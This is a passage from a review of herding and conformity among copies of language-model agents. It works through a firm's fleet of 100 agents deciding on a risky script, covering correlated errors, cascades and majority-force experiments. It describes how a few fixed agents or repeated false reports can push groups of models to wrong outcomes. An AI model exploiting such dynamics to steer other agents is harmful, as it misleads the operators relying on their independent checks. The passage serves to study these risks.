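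Ross, So and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with simulated trading in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. They gave seven models the same 64 market scenarios and measured the part of each model's trades that the gap between price and true value did not explain. They compared these unexplained parts across all 21 pairs of models. The more capable the two models were on general benchmarks, the more closely the unexplained parts of their trades matched. Having the same provider did not predict a match.

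This is weaker evidence about providers than about capability. The models came from four companies, with at most two from each, so only about three of the 21 pairs shared a provider. The experiment also compared different models, so it does not show that copies of one model behave independently. *SynthAVE* may overstate the effect of a shared family, because its same-family pairs seem to include one model with different prompts. The results all indicate that replacing a copy with a different model helps, but they differ on how much the replacement's provider matters.

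Ross and colleagues use a version of the formula for N_eff to describe the variance that remains after averaging. If each agent's departures have variance σ², the variance of the average departure across N agents is (1−ρ)σ²/N + ρσ². The first term shrinks as N grows, but the second, which they call a risk floor, stays the same. In their panel the floor was 0.010, about half the variance of a single model, so averaging any number of such models could not have reduced the variance much more than averaging two independent ones.

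Training on the same data may be enough to produce correlated errors. *Harnessing Disagreement* (McDonnell, Singh and colleagues, 2026), cited by Bhardwaj and colleagues, describes two agents that learned to rate the severity of network alerts from the same 175,341 records. Neither was a language model. One was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and the other classified each case by its five most similar past cases. They were wrong on 19.3% and 19.7% of new cases, and both were wrong on 13.4%, which is 3.53 times the 3.8% expected if their errors were independent. The two methods have little in common, so the shared records and features are the likelier cause of the shared errors.

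The system sent alerts for human review partly based on whether the two agents disagreed, so errors on which they agreed were hard to catch. The agents agreed in 90.6% of the cases that the system wrongly rated as less severe than they were. When McDonnell and colleagues made the random forest larger, it became slightly more accurate, but the agents also disagreed slightly less often (13.8% of cases instead of 15.3%). These changes are consistent with the findings in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* and Ross and colleagues' panel, where more capable models were also more alike.

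Choosing alike helps when the agents are right. When Ross and colleagues replaced random traders with language models in a simulated market, the price followed the asset's true value more closely. In another version, every agent read the same eight comments each round, all falsely claiming that the estimate of the asset's value was 25% to 30% too high. Adding more language models then made the error worse. With only language models trading, the price was five to seven times as far from the true value as with only random traders.

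### Ten agreeing copies

Theories of herding assume that people have separate evidence and separate interests. Copies of a model that work for one operator may have neither, which would change what the theories predict about them.

Suppose ten agents post their check results in the log and all ten read "safe". If the checks err independently, the odds that the script is safe are about 4,800 to 1, as with any surplus of ten "safe" readings. If all ten agents in effect ran the same check, the odds are 7 to 3. Most real cases lie between these, but much closer to 7 to 3 than one might expect. If there is just a 1% chance that the ten checks share a single result, and they are otherwise independent, the odds are only about 12 to 1. Ten independent checks would so rarely all read "safe" on a harmful script that, when this happens, a shared error is the most likely cause.

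The correlation between checks in this case is only 0.01, so the effective number of checks, N_eff, is 9.2 out of 10. But N_eff describes how much an average varies, and it can badly overstate the evidence in a unanimous result. Under the same assumptions, nine "safe" readings and one "harmful" reading would be stronger evidence of safety than ten "safe" readings, with odds of about 880 to 1, because the "harmful" reading rules out a shared result.

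Correlated readings weaken the case for showing agents one another's evidence, because that case relies on later readings to correct early mistakes. If all the checks share one result but the agents treat them as independent, the first three readings on a harmful script are all "safe" 30% of the time, which is enough to pass a threshold of 0.9. Agent 3 and the 97 agents after it then run the script, and no later reading contradicts the first three.

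People often treat correlated evidence as independent, a mistake economists call correlation neglect. Suppose that each agent posts a running total that counts +1 for every "safe" reading and −1 for every "harmful" one. Agent 1 posts its own reading. Agents 2 and 3 then act at the same time, each adding its own reading to agent 1's total. If agent 4 simply adds up all three totals, it counts agent 1's reading three times. To count each reading once, it should add the totals of agents 2 and 3 and subtract agent 1's. *Extensive Imitation is Irrational and Harmful* (Eyster and Rabin, 2013) calls this "anti-imitation" and shows that rational observers must do it in most natural settings where people do not act strictly one after another.

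In the single-file version of Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker's experiment, subjects moved one at a time and only had to add their own signal to the previous person's total. Even then, only 75% did so.

People who treat every earlier choice as separate evidence are also hard to correct. Eyster and Rabin, in *Rational and Naive Herding*, show that they can become fully confident in a wrong choice and may do worse on average than if they had observed nobody. An agent that reads ten runs in the firm's log as ten independent checks is more than 99.9% sure that the script is safe, instead of 75%, so the weak announcement that could end a rational cascade doesn't change its choice.

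Some language models count copies of the same report as additional evidence. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, gave models false claims about invented people, supported by either one news report or three identical copies from different outlets. Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of the claims with one report and 71% with three copies, while phi4 accepted 21% and 90%. Telling these two small models that the copies were reprints of one story made no significant difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 76% of the claims with three copies, but none when told they were reprints.

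Stronger models can combine related evidence correctly if they know how it is related. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave models three reports from each of two sources, with each report right 65% of the time. They told the models how strongly reports from the same source depended on one another. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right answer in nearly every case. Claude Haiku 5.5 counted three completely dependent reports as 2.9 independent ones instead of one. When the researchers replaced the numbers with a verbal description of the dependence, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were exactly right in fewer than half of the cases. Opus was still close, counting three mildly dependent reports as 1.86 independent ones when the correct value was 1.70.

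An agent that reads the firm's log has no such description and cannot work one out from the entries. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proves that reports alone are generally not enough to distinguish copies of one piece of evidence from independent confirmation. When agents' reports on a single source were combined as if they were independent, increasing the number of reports from 1 to 32 reduced the share of confidence intervals that contained the true value from 94% to 26%. The agents' errors in reading the same source had a correlation of about 0.72.

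Copies may also be especially likely to adopt one another's mistakes. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models adopt a source's error more often when it matches an answer they already find plausible. An error made by one copy will often be plausible to the others.

### Acting for the agents that come later

Agents working for one operator also have a reason to act on the results of their own checks, so that later agents can learn from those results. The self-interested people in Banerjee's model lack this motive. Smith, Sørensen and Tian (2021) work out how people in a herding model should act if they also care about those who come after them, in *Informational Herding, Optimal Experimentation, and Contrarianism*.

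In the simplest example, a professor chooses whether to write a "high-brow" or a "low-brow" paper, and a student sees that choice and then faces the same decision. One type of paper is in fashion, and a paper earns 1 if it matches the fashion and loses 1 if it does not. The professor and the student each have a private signal σ between 0 and 1. A signal favours high-brow by a ratio of 2σ to 1, so no signal favours it by more than 2 to 1.

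A professor who cares only about his own paper always writes a low-brow one if the shared belief that high-brow is right is below 1/3, because no signal can then raise his own belief above 50%. The student learns nothing from his choice and ignores her own signal. A professor who cares only about the student would use his signal at any shared belief above 1/5. If the shared belief is 25%, for example, he writes a high-brow paper whenever his signal is above 0.82, which happens about one time in five. He then thinks high-brow has only a 35% to 40% chance of being right, but his choice raises the student's belief to 38%, so her own signal can now affect what she does.

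The same pattern holds in the full model, which has an endless line of people. The more weight people give to those who come later, the smaller the range of shared beliefs at which they should ignore their own evidence. This range never disappears, because copying is best once the shared belief is strong enough. But the chance that people herd on the wrong choice falls toward zero as the weight on later people grows.

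Smith and colleagues also show that efficient behaviour requires a person to be surer before taking an action the more popular it already is. When almost everyone is running the script, another run conveys little, whereas a refusal is rare and therefore informative. This result depends on signals that vary smoothly, so it need not hold at every step for the firm's agents, whose checks return only "safe" or "harmful". The result about ignoring one's own evidence less often does not depend on that condition.

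A simple plan shows how much the firm could gain with equal stakes. Suppose the first 21 agents follow their own checks whatever the log shows, and the other 79 follow the majority of those 21. On a harmful script, about six of the first 21 run it, and the majority is wrong less than 3% of the time. The average is about 8 runs, compared with about 25 when each agent does what is best for its own part of the records, and 30 with no log.

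Self-interested people would need an incentive to follow such a plan, and Smith and colleagues design one that rewards a person when the next person makes the same choice. Agents that all aim for the best result for the fleet would not need this incentive, because under the best plan none of them could improve the result by departing from it alone. Smith and colleagues also cite an experiment by March and Ziegelmeyer (2020) that found evidence of such contrarian behaviour among altruistic people.

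Copies could still apply the idea badly. If agents that start together and see the same log all decide to be the useful dissenter, they still all make the same choice. If they all ran the same check, none has separate evidence to reveal. An agent that has such evidence may fail to press it, as often happened when Anthropic gave the decisive facts to a single member of a group.

### No career to protect

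People also herd to protect their reputations. Scharfstein and Stein's *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990) argues that managers may copy one another's investments even when their own information points the other way. In their model, able managers receive similar information because they all see something of the truth, while less able managers receive noise. Because nobody knows for certain which managers are able, a manager who makes the same choice as others looks more able, and a shared mistake damages a manager's reputation less than a mistake made alone.

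This reasoning does not apply to copies of one model. An agent that fails alone does not show that it is less able than the other 99, since they all run the same model. Anthropic also notes that agents have no reputation to lose and no colleagues who remember them. The firm's agents should therefore be more willing than managers to act on a "harmful" reading when every other agent has run the script.

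But training may give agents a different reason to go along with what they see in the log. Developers train models to follow instructions and to produce answers that people rate highly. Anthropic points out that most applications test models in settings where their only aim is to do what a user asks. An agent may therefore defer to a log entry even when the entry is neither an instruction nor good evidence.

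In an Anthropic experiment consistent with this, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. Nobody told the agent that a scout might be unreliable, but it could find out by noticing contradictions between reports. As the lies became more frequent, the share of correct choices fell to 62% for Claude Sonnet models but stayed near 85% for Claude Mythos 5. The experiment cannot show whether the weaker models deferred to the scouts or missed the contradictions.

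A manager who herds out of concern for a career should stop when nobody can see or judge the choice, whereas trained deference should persist in private. Trained deference should probably also depend more on an entry's wording. An entry such as "approved, please run" might have more influence than a bare record of a run, even if neither contains evidence.

### Choosing for every copy

An agent that knows it is one of many copies also has reason to consider the effect of all of them making the same choice. Suppose that cleaning up one part of the records is a gain of 1 for the firm, and that losing one part is a loss of 1 because staff can restore it. Losing all 100 parts would close the firm, a loss of 1,000. An agent that considers only its own part will run the script if it is more than 50% sure that the script is safe, so a single "safe" reading is enough. If all copies will choose as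 it does, the possible gain is 100 and the possible loss is 1,000, so the agent should be at least 91% sure. The threshold would be the same in both cases if losing all 100 parts were only 100 times as bad as losing one.

Copies rarely match perfectly, but the correlation measures how well one agent's choice predicts the others'. With p = 0.3 and ρ = 0.5, each other agent runs a harmful script with probability 65% if one agent runs it, and 15% if that agent declines. Across the other 99 agents, the expected number of runs differs by about 50. In general the difference is (N−1)ρ, the same term that increases the variance of the total.

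Decision theorists disagree about whether the agent should consider these other runs. Some think it should consider only what its own action causes, namely what happens to its own part of the records. Others think it should treat its choice as evidence of what the other copies will do. Smith and colleagues' result about teams concerns whether one agent could do better by changing its plan while the others keep theirs, but an exact copy in the same situation may be unable to change its plan alone. The firm can avoid this puzzle because a change to its instructions reaches every copy at once.

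Copies of a model can choose alike without each reasoning as if it were choosing for all of them. In Anthropic's prisoner's dilemma, the agents defected together. An agent that expected the others to make the same choice would have cooperated, because everyone does better when all cooperate than when all defect.

Sometimes the best common choice is to leave the decision to chance. If all 100 of the firm's agents were in the same situation, a fixed rule could not pick one to try the script first. If each agent instead ran the script with probability 1%, about one part of the records would be at risk on average, and the other agents could wait to see the result. In about 37% of cases no agent would run the script, and they could try again. But this works only if the agents' random choices are independent. In the experiment by Ezaki and colleagues, isolated calls to the same model mostly made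 the same choice when they received the same random identifier, so the firm's agents would need separate random numbers from outside the model.

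## How strongly an agent follows what it sees others do

Experiments measure how often language models follow their peers in practice, whether or not they should in theory. Conformity is an agent's measured tendency to change its answer toward that of its peers. It can be plotted as a curve that shows how the chance of an agent choosing an option depends on the share of its peers that chose it. To draw the curve for the firm's agents, an experimenter could show one agent many versions of the log, with 10%, 20% or 90% of earlier agents running the script, and count how often the agent then runs it. An agent that ignores the log produces a flat line, and one that always joins the majority produces a step at 50%.

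### One number for the pull of the majority

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, measured this curve for ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families. The paper appeared in *Science Advances* in 2026, but the models all date from 2024 or earlier. Each agent in a group supported one of two meaningless options, the letters "k" and "z". A program repeatedly picked one agent at random, showed it a list of all the other agents and the letters they supported, and asked which letter it wanted to support. The agents had no memory and got no reward for agreeing.

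Let m be the share of agents supporting the first option minus the share supporting the second. An even split gives m = 0, a 60% majority gives m = 0.2, and unanimity gives m = 1. For nine of the ten models, the chance of choosing the first option was close to

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(βm)],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The exception was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which leaned slightly against small majorities. The only thing that differs between models is β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force. At β = 0 the agent in effect tosses a coin, and as β grows the curve approaches a step.

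Suppose 60% of a group supports "k". At β = 1.5, the next agent chooses "k" with probability 65%, so the majority tends to grow. At β = 0.8, the probability is 58%, so the majority tends to shrink. The threshold is β = 1 because tanh(βm) is about βm when the margin m is small, so each round of choices multiplies the margin by roughly β.

| Majority force β | Chance of joining a 60% majority | Where a large group settles | Largest group likely to become unanimous |
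|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 58% | 50 to 50 | Only by chance |
| 1.5 | 65% | 93 to 7 | About 20 |
| 2 | 69% | 98 to 2 | About 55 |
| 3 | 77% | Over 99 to 1 | About 400 |

Physicists use the same formula in the Curie–Weiss model of a ferromagnet such as iron, where each atom is a tiny magnet that points up or down. Each atom tends to point the way most of the others do, while heat disturbs it at random. In hot iron, β is below 1 and as many atoms point up as down. As the iron cools, β passes 1 and a majority in one direction can sustain itself. Researchers can therefore use physicists' results about large groups, but the shared formula doesn't mean that language models work like atoms. β is also not the "temperature" setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Changing that setting from 0.2 to 1.0 made no substantial difference to the curves.

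### Why a group can be too large to agree

A stable majority is easier to reach than unanimity. Even if everyone else supports "k", an agent still chooses "z" with a probability of about e^(−2β). In a group of N agents, about N × e^(−2β) of them will therefore stray in each round. The group can become unanimous only if that number is below about one, which requires

β > ½ ln N.

De Marzo and colleagues derive the same threshold by calculating how much the margin fluctuates. Above the threshold, the time a group needs to agree grows only with the logarithm of N, but below it the time grows exponentially, so in practice a large group never agrees.

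For most of the models, β also fell as the group grew, which further limited the size of a unanimous group. De Marzo and colleagues attribute the fall to the social setting rather than to the difficulty of reading longer lists, because the models did about equally well on simple counting tasks whatever the list's length. They estimated the critical size, beyond which agreement becomes unlikely, at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tested. In another simulation, 150 Llama agents split into separate groups whenever they failed to agree, until the groups were small enough to be stable. One group of 25 quickly became unanimous.

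The paper compares these sizes with Dunbar's number, a disputed limit of about 200 on the informal relationships a person can maintain. The comparison is loose because, as Öz (2026) points out in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, people coordinate through relationships, language and institutions, whereas these agents saw only a list of choices.

The critical size is also a poor guide to safety for an operator, because agents in a fleet above that size can still herd without being unanimous. With β = 2, a fleet of 100 agents is above its critical size and will probably never be unanimous, but about 98 of the agents will settle on the same option. For a firm whose records are divided among the agents, losing 98 parts is nearly as bad as losing all 100.

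Newer models may not have the same limit. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, measured β for Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini in groups of 20 to 500, and found that β stayed about the same or rose slightly as the groups grew. The wording and the options differed from those in the earlier experiment, so the models may not be the only reason for the different result. But if β does not fall as groups grow, the size of the largest group that can become unanimous grows as e^(2β), and about 3,000 agents running a model with β = 4 could reach agreement.

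### When agents lean toward one option

Real choices are rarely as neutral as "k" and "z". The 2026 study gave nine models 100 pairs of opinions, from "renewable energy" against "fossil fuels" to "cats" against "dogs", and added a bias h to the law:

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(β(m + h))].

A positive h favours the first option. If β is above 1 and h is small enough, a group has two stable states, one on the side its agents lean toward and one on the other. The largest bias that still permits both is

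h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β),

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. At β = 2 this comes to about 0.27.

Suppose the firm's agents lean toward declining, with β = 2 and a bias of 0.2. An agent that sees an evenly split log declines 69% of the time, and a fleet that starts from an even split ends up with nearly all its agents declining. But if more than about 72% of the starting entries are runs, the majority's influence outweighs the bias, and the share of agents running the script settles at about 94%. Agents in the experiments could change their minds repeatedly, whereas the firm's agents choose once. If they choose in turn, the share of runs moves toward the same levels, but more slowly.

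Groups of 50 Gemma 3 27B agents chose between defining gender by self-identification and by biological sex. Groups that started evenly split always moved to self-identification, but when 90% of the agents started on biological sex, virtually every group stayed there. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, groups using the same model always ended up at renewable energy, whatever the starting split. Groups could get stuck, as they did on the gender question, on over 60% of opinion pairs for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for a Gemini 2.5 Flash model and about 30% for GPT-5 mini.

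A temporary influence could also have a lasting effect. On the gender question, De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents that never changed their position to a group of 50, then removed them. The group stayed on the side the added agents had pushed it to. Its agents had no memory, but the shift persisted because each one read the list of current opinions afresh. On some questions, fixed agents equal to less than 10% of the group were enough to have this effect.

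De Marzo and colleagues call such groups collections of "individually aligned" agents in a "misaligned" state, which are stronger terms than the experiment supports. "Misaligned" here means only that the group holds the opposite view to the one it would reach from an even start, and the term covers opinions about cats and dogs as well as politics. The agents gave bare answers with reasoning switched off or at its minimum, had no evidence, and lost nothing by joining the other side. Still, the experiment shows that testing one copy of a model on its own does not establish what a group of copies will choose.

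*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) shows, with a different game, that the number of copies also matters. Agents met in pairs, and each picked one of two words without seeing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the words matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent remembered only its last five meetings, so it had only 1,365 possible memory states. The researchers recorded each model's chance of choosing either word in every state, then simulated groups of any size without calling the model again.

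Interaction amplified some of the agents' initial preferences, reversed others, and created new ones. For the words "her" and "his", single agents of all four models had nearly identical tendencies, but groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his". For another pair of words, a single Llama agent preferred one, but groups of six or more moved to the other.

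Larger groups were more predictable. For one pair of words, groups of GPT-4o agents settled on the same one of the two words in 60% of runs with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with 100 and all runs with 1,000. A few chance matches at the start decide the outcome in a small group, but in a large group they cancel out and a slight but consistent bias in how the model responds to its memories decides it. The outcome would therefore have looked nearly random in a pilot with three agents, even though a fleet of 1,000 would have chosen the same word every time. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

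Flint's large groups nearly always agreed, while De Marzo's large groups of 2024 models often could not. This could be because Flint's agents met one partner at a time, instead of reading a list of everyone's choices, and earned points for matching. Because of the points, Flint's game tests how agents reach agreement as much as how readily they conform.

If one agent's curve can predict a whole group's behaviour, an operator could test a single agent before starting 100. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) tested this with agents that decided whether to share a post after seeing how many of the accounts they followed had shared it. The measured curve predicted whether posts would spread through full simulations, and how many agents had to share a post at the start for it to take off. This worked only when the measurement included the number of contacts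 an agent could see, and the curve changed with the content of the post. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, reports that a simple stand-in for the average agent becomes more accurate as the group grows if all agents see the same overall figure, but not if each sees only its neighbours.

### What shifts the curve

An agent's confidence in its own answer strongly affects whether it follows a peer. In *Herd Behavior*, Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025) gave agents multiple-choice questions, measured their confidence in each answer as the probability they assigned to it, and then showed them one peer's answer. Agents changed their answers 48% of the time when the peer gave the option they had rated second, and 29% of the time when the peer gave the option they had rated least likely. They did so most often when they had little confidence in their own answer and rated the peer's answer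 as fairly likely. When the peer gave the second-rated option, agents changed their answers 58% of the time on a set of very hard science questions and 9% of the time on an easier set.

Perceived peer confidence, as Cho and colleagues use the term, is therefore how plausible the agent finds the peer's answer, not how sure the peer sounds. The peer's credentials, which they tested separately, mattered less. Agents changed their answer 51% of the time when the peer had a graduate degree and 46% when it had a high-school diploma.

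The layout of the peers' answers also mattered. When agents read a count or percentage for each option, they mostly kept their answer if more peers agreed than disagreed, and often changed it otherwise. When they read a list of names or each peer's answer separately, they changed mainly if no more than two peers agreed with them. Adding the peers' reasons led to the most changes overall, chiefly on factual questions. Agents also followed disagreeing peers more when the disagreeing answers came first. In the firm's case, this suggests that an agent whose check reads "harmful" might respond differently to a log that gives only the totals, "60 runs, 40 refusals", than to one that lists all 100 entries. It might also respond differently if the log shows the runs at the top.

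How often agents follow their peers also depends on who those peers are. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 open-weight models a wrong answer that seven peers agreed on. The models switched from their own answer to the wrong one 13.3% of the time, or 6.7% when told to reason first. A comparable experiment with people in 1990 found 32%. Conformity rose to 16.7% in models and 58% in people when the peers belonged to their own group, and fell to 7.6% and 8% when the peers belonged to another group.

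In classic experiments, a single ally who gave the right answer cut people's conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. In the experiment by Soffer and colleagues, however, a correct ally from the majority's own group had no measurable effect on the models. A correct ally from a different group made them more likely to follow a wrong majority from their own group, at a rate of 21.4%. If the firm's agents regard one another as one group, a single entry reading "check found the script harmful" may persuade far fewer of them than the human results suggest.

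### Misleading and correcting

Conformity does more harm when agents take up wrong answers more readily than right ones, as four small open-weight models from 2023 and 2024 did in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026). Each model answered a question, saw the answers of six simulated peers and answered again. When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, the models abandoned a right answer 62.9% of the time, 47 percentage points more than when the peers were divided (15.6%). When all six gave the right answer, the models corrected a wrong answer 51.5% of the time, up 19 points from 32.7%.

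The choice of baseline exaggerates this gap. When the peers were divided, three gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one, so the right answer was already the most common. Making the peers unanimously wrong reversed that lead, while making them unanimously right only widened it. The rates under unanimous peers, 62.9% and 51.5%, are much closer. Qu and colleagues also note that the questions a model first got wrong were probably harder, so peers were less likely to correct it.

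The averages hide large differences between models. Qwen2.5-7B almost always followed unanimous peers, giving up 95.5% of its right answers and correcting 98.2% of its wrong ones. Gemma-2-9B gave up 18.4% and corrected only 5%. Some of the changes were not conformity, since the models changed their answers 25% of the time even when all six peers said they were unsure. The evidence therefore only suggests that these models are easier to mislead than to correct, and extending it to much stronger models would be risky.

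### Conformity or inference

An agent that follows its peers may be making a sensible inference. Suppose a model gets 80% of questions with two options right, and six peers who each get 60% right all disagree with it. If the peers err independently, the odds are almost 3 to 1 that they are right, so the model should change its answer. It should keep its answer if the peers are copies that in effect produced one answer, because the odds are then almost 3 to 1 in its favour. Qu and colleagues did not tell the models in their experiments how accurate the peers were or whether their answers were independent, so a high rate of abandoning right answers does not by itself show that the models reasoned badly.

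A curve based on shares can't settle the question either. If every entry in the firm's log reflected an independent check, 6 runs out of 10 would give odds of about 5 to 1 that the script is safe, and 60 out of 100 would give odds of more than 20 million to 1. If the entries came from a cascade, 99 runs would be no stronger evidence than two. The rational response to a 60% majority therefore depends on how many independent checks produced it, and the majority-force law has no term for that number. In the game with "k" and "z", agents had nothing to infer from the choices of others, so that experiment measures a pull that exists without any evidence.

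One of three better designs uses questions that the model never gets wrong alone. PsyPost's *artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* describes a test in which models compared the lengths of lines. They were right every time on their own but began to give wrong answers after reading a group's wrong answers. The group's answers can't have been better evidence than the model's own judgement, although a model may not know how reliable that judgement is.

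Soffer and colleagues told models that they belonged to "Group Blue" and that their peers belonged either to the same group or to "Group Green". The models adopted the wrong answer 16.4% of the time when Blue peers gave it and 4.2% when Green peers did. The colours carried no information about the peers' accuracy, so accuracy cannot explain the difference. The models also conformed more to peers labelled as AI (17.4%) than to peers labelled as human (11.8%), but that label might carry information about reliability.

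The most informative design gives the accuracy of every source, so the experimenter can calculate the right answer. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) used this design with nine models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received one private signal and the decisions of one to three advisers, all equally accurate, and reasoned step by step before deciding. The study estimated how much weight the models gave each source, with 1 as the correct weight. The table converts those weights into the factor by which one signal changed the odds.

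| Scenario and accuracy of each signal | Correct factor | Factor applied to an adviser | Factor applied to the model's own signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal, 55% | 1.22 | 1.37 | 1.18 |
| Medical, 67% | 2.00 | 1.58 | 1.48 |
| Investment, 70% | 2.33 | 1.82 | 2.06 |

The models gave too much weight to advisers who knew almost nothing and too little to those who knew more. The study attributes the excess weight in the legal scenario to something like social pressure, which takes over when evidence is weak. A simpler explanation is that the models didn't distinguish enough between weak and strong advisers. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, and because the advisers' accuracy changed together with the scenario, the legal setting itself may have played a part. Whether an adviser was labelled human or AI made no difference, unlike in the experiment by Soffer and colleagues, perhaps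 because the label matters less when a model already knows how accurate the adviser is.

The signals in the investment scenario are as accurate as the firm's checks. When the models' own signal and the advisers' decisions cancelled out, the models followed their own signal 61% of the time, whereas a purely rational agent would be indifferent. If the firm's agents did the same, the chance of a wrong cascade would fall from 25% to about 23%. But the models in the experiment knew that each adviser was right 70% of the time, and the firm's log doesn't record how accurate its agents are. Hashemi and colleagues' song experiment is closer to the firm's situation, because its agents saw only how often earlier agents had recommended each song.

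## Whether groups of agents run away with an early choice

In most experiments on conformity, the researchers write the peers' answers in advance, so an agent's choice can't affect what the next agent sees. But in a fleet with a shared log, each choice becomes evidence for the agents that follow. If six of the first ten agents run the clean-up script, the eleventh sees that most of them ran it. If that persuades the eleventh to run it too, the twelfth sees a larger majority.

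Whether this loop magnifies an early accident depends on how strongly agents respond to earlier agents' choices. Suppose 30% of the firm's agents would run the script on their own, but by chance six of the first ten run it. Each later agent either uses its own judgement or copies one earlier agent, picked at random from the log. If half of them copy, the share of runs falls on average from 60% after ten agents to about 40% after 100. If nine in ten copy, it falls only to about 54%. If a share c of the agents copy, the average excess over the 30% baseline shrinks in proportion to 1/N^(1−c), where N is the number of agents so far.

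Proportional copying slows a group's drift back toward its independent baseline but does not prevent it. A group runs away with an early choice when agents respond more than proportionally to the choices they observe, as they do to small majorities when the majority force is above 1. In a fleet of 100 agents, the two cases can look alike because the last agent may choose before the group has drifted back far.

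### The Music Lab

The classic test of this loop used people. A real market has only one history, so studying it cannot show whether a hit was bound to succeed. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) therefore ran several histories side by side. On their website, the Music Lab, 14,341 people could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands.

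Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others entered one of eight separate worlds, where they also saw how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Downloads in the first group measured a song's appeal, and the differences among the eight worlds showed how much of its success was luck. In one experiment the songs appeared in random order in a grid. In another they appeared in a single column with the most downloaded at the top.

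In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group, and the hits differed from world to world. Ranking the songs by downloads strengthened both effects. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest.

In a follow-up study, *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) showed 12,207 participants an inverted version of the songs' true popularity, so that unpopular songs looked like hits. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, although the most appealing songs eventually recovered.

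### Thirteen models and 48 songs

Hashemi and colleagues adapted the Music Lab for language models. For each of 13 models, they ran 16 worlds in which agents saw the number of recommendations beside each title. Eight of these worlds listed the titles in random order, and the other eight listed them from most to least recommended and stated this order in the prompt. With the independent world, that made 17 worlds and 12,960 agents per model.

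Each agent received an invented person's age, gender, country and favourite kinds of music. It saw all 48 titles, picked four songs, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each one. The counts were visible both when it picked songs and when it decided on recommendations, so popularity could lead agents to read a song's lyrics and also affect what they thought of them. A song that no agent picked could not gain recommendations.

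Five of the models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. The other eight, including GPT-4o and Gemma 3 4B, answered directly.

The main measure, divergence, is how far a world's recommendations moved from the independent baseline. If p is a song's share of all recommendations in one world and b is its share in the independent world, the divergence is the sum over all songs of p × log(p/b). It is zero when the two sets of shares match. With natural logarithms, a divergence of D means that a typical recommendation went to a song whose share was about e^D times its baseline share.

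Divergence rose above the baseline in every model whenever agents could see the counts. On average, it was about nine times the human figure when titles were in random order and about four times when the list was ranked. With ranked lists, models that answered directly averaged 1.62, so a typical recommendation went to a song with about five times its baseline share. Reasoning models diverged less than a third as much as those models. GPT-5's divergence was close to the human figure, while Gemma 3 4B's was more than eight times as high as the human figure.

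Seeing counts could cause a large divergence by pushing agents toward the same songs in every world, so Hashemi and colleagues also measured unpredictability, the average difference in a song's share between two worlds with the same model. For the models that answered directly, unpredictability was about ten times as high with ranked lists as it was between groups that saw no counts. Making two of the ranked-list worlds match would have required moving about 70% of the recommendations in one of them to different songs, compared with about 7% for two groups that saw no counts.

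These models were more than twice as unpredictable as people. Reasoning models were only modestly more unpredictable than people on average, and with ranked lists Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly less unpredictable than people.

### How much the first 30 agents decide

The first 30 agents in a world strongly influenced what the remaining 690 recommended. For worlds with ranked lists, the table gives the correlation of songs' shares with the independent baseline, and the correlation of their shares among the first 30 agents with their shares among all later ones.

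| Population | Match with the independent baseline | Match between the first 30 and later agents |
|---|---|---|
| People (Music Lab) | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.12 | Over 0.99 |

The gap between the two columns is better evidence of copying than a high figure in the last column, because copies of one model often agree without seeing any counts. In the Gemma 3 4B worlds, later agents reproduced the early ranking almost exactly, and that ranking had little to do with what the model's agents chose independently. For GPT-5 the gap is small.

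People in the Music Lab followed the early ranking only when the songs were listed in ranked order. When the songs were in random order, the first 30 participants predicted later downloads much worse than the baseline (0.32 versus 0.74). Among the models, the early agents predicted better than the baseline in 12 of 13 cases, even with titles in random order.

More capable models herded less. With ranked lists, the correlation between a model's score on a general capability index and its divergence was −0.85. The effect of reasoning before answering was less clear, because the reasoning models were also more capable on average. GPT-5 nano, which reasons, has a lower capability score than Claude Haiku 4.5, which answered directly, and it strayed further from its baseline.

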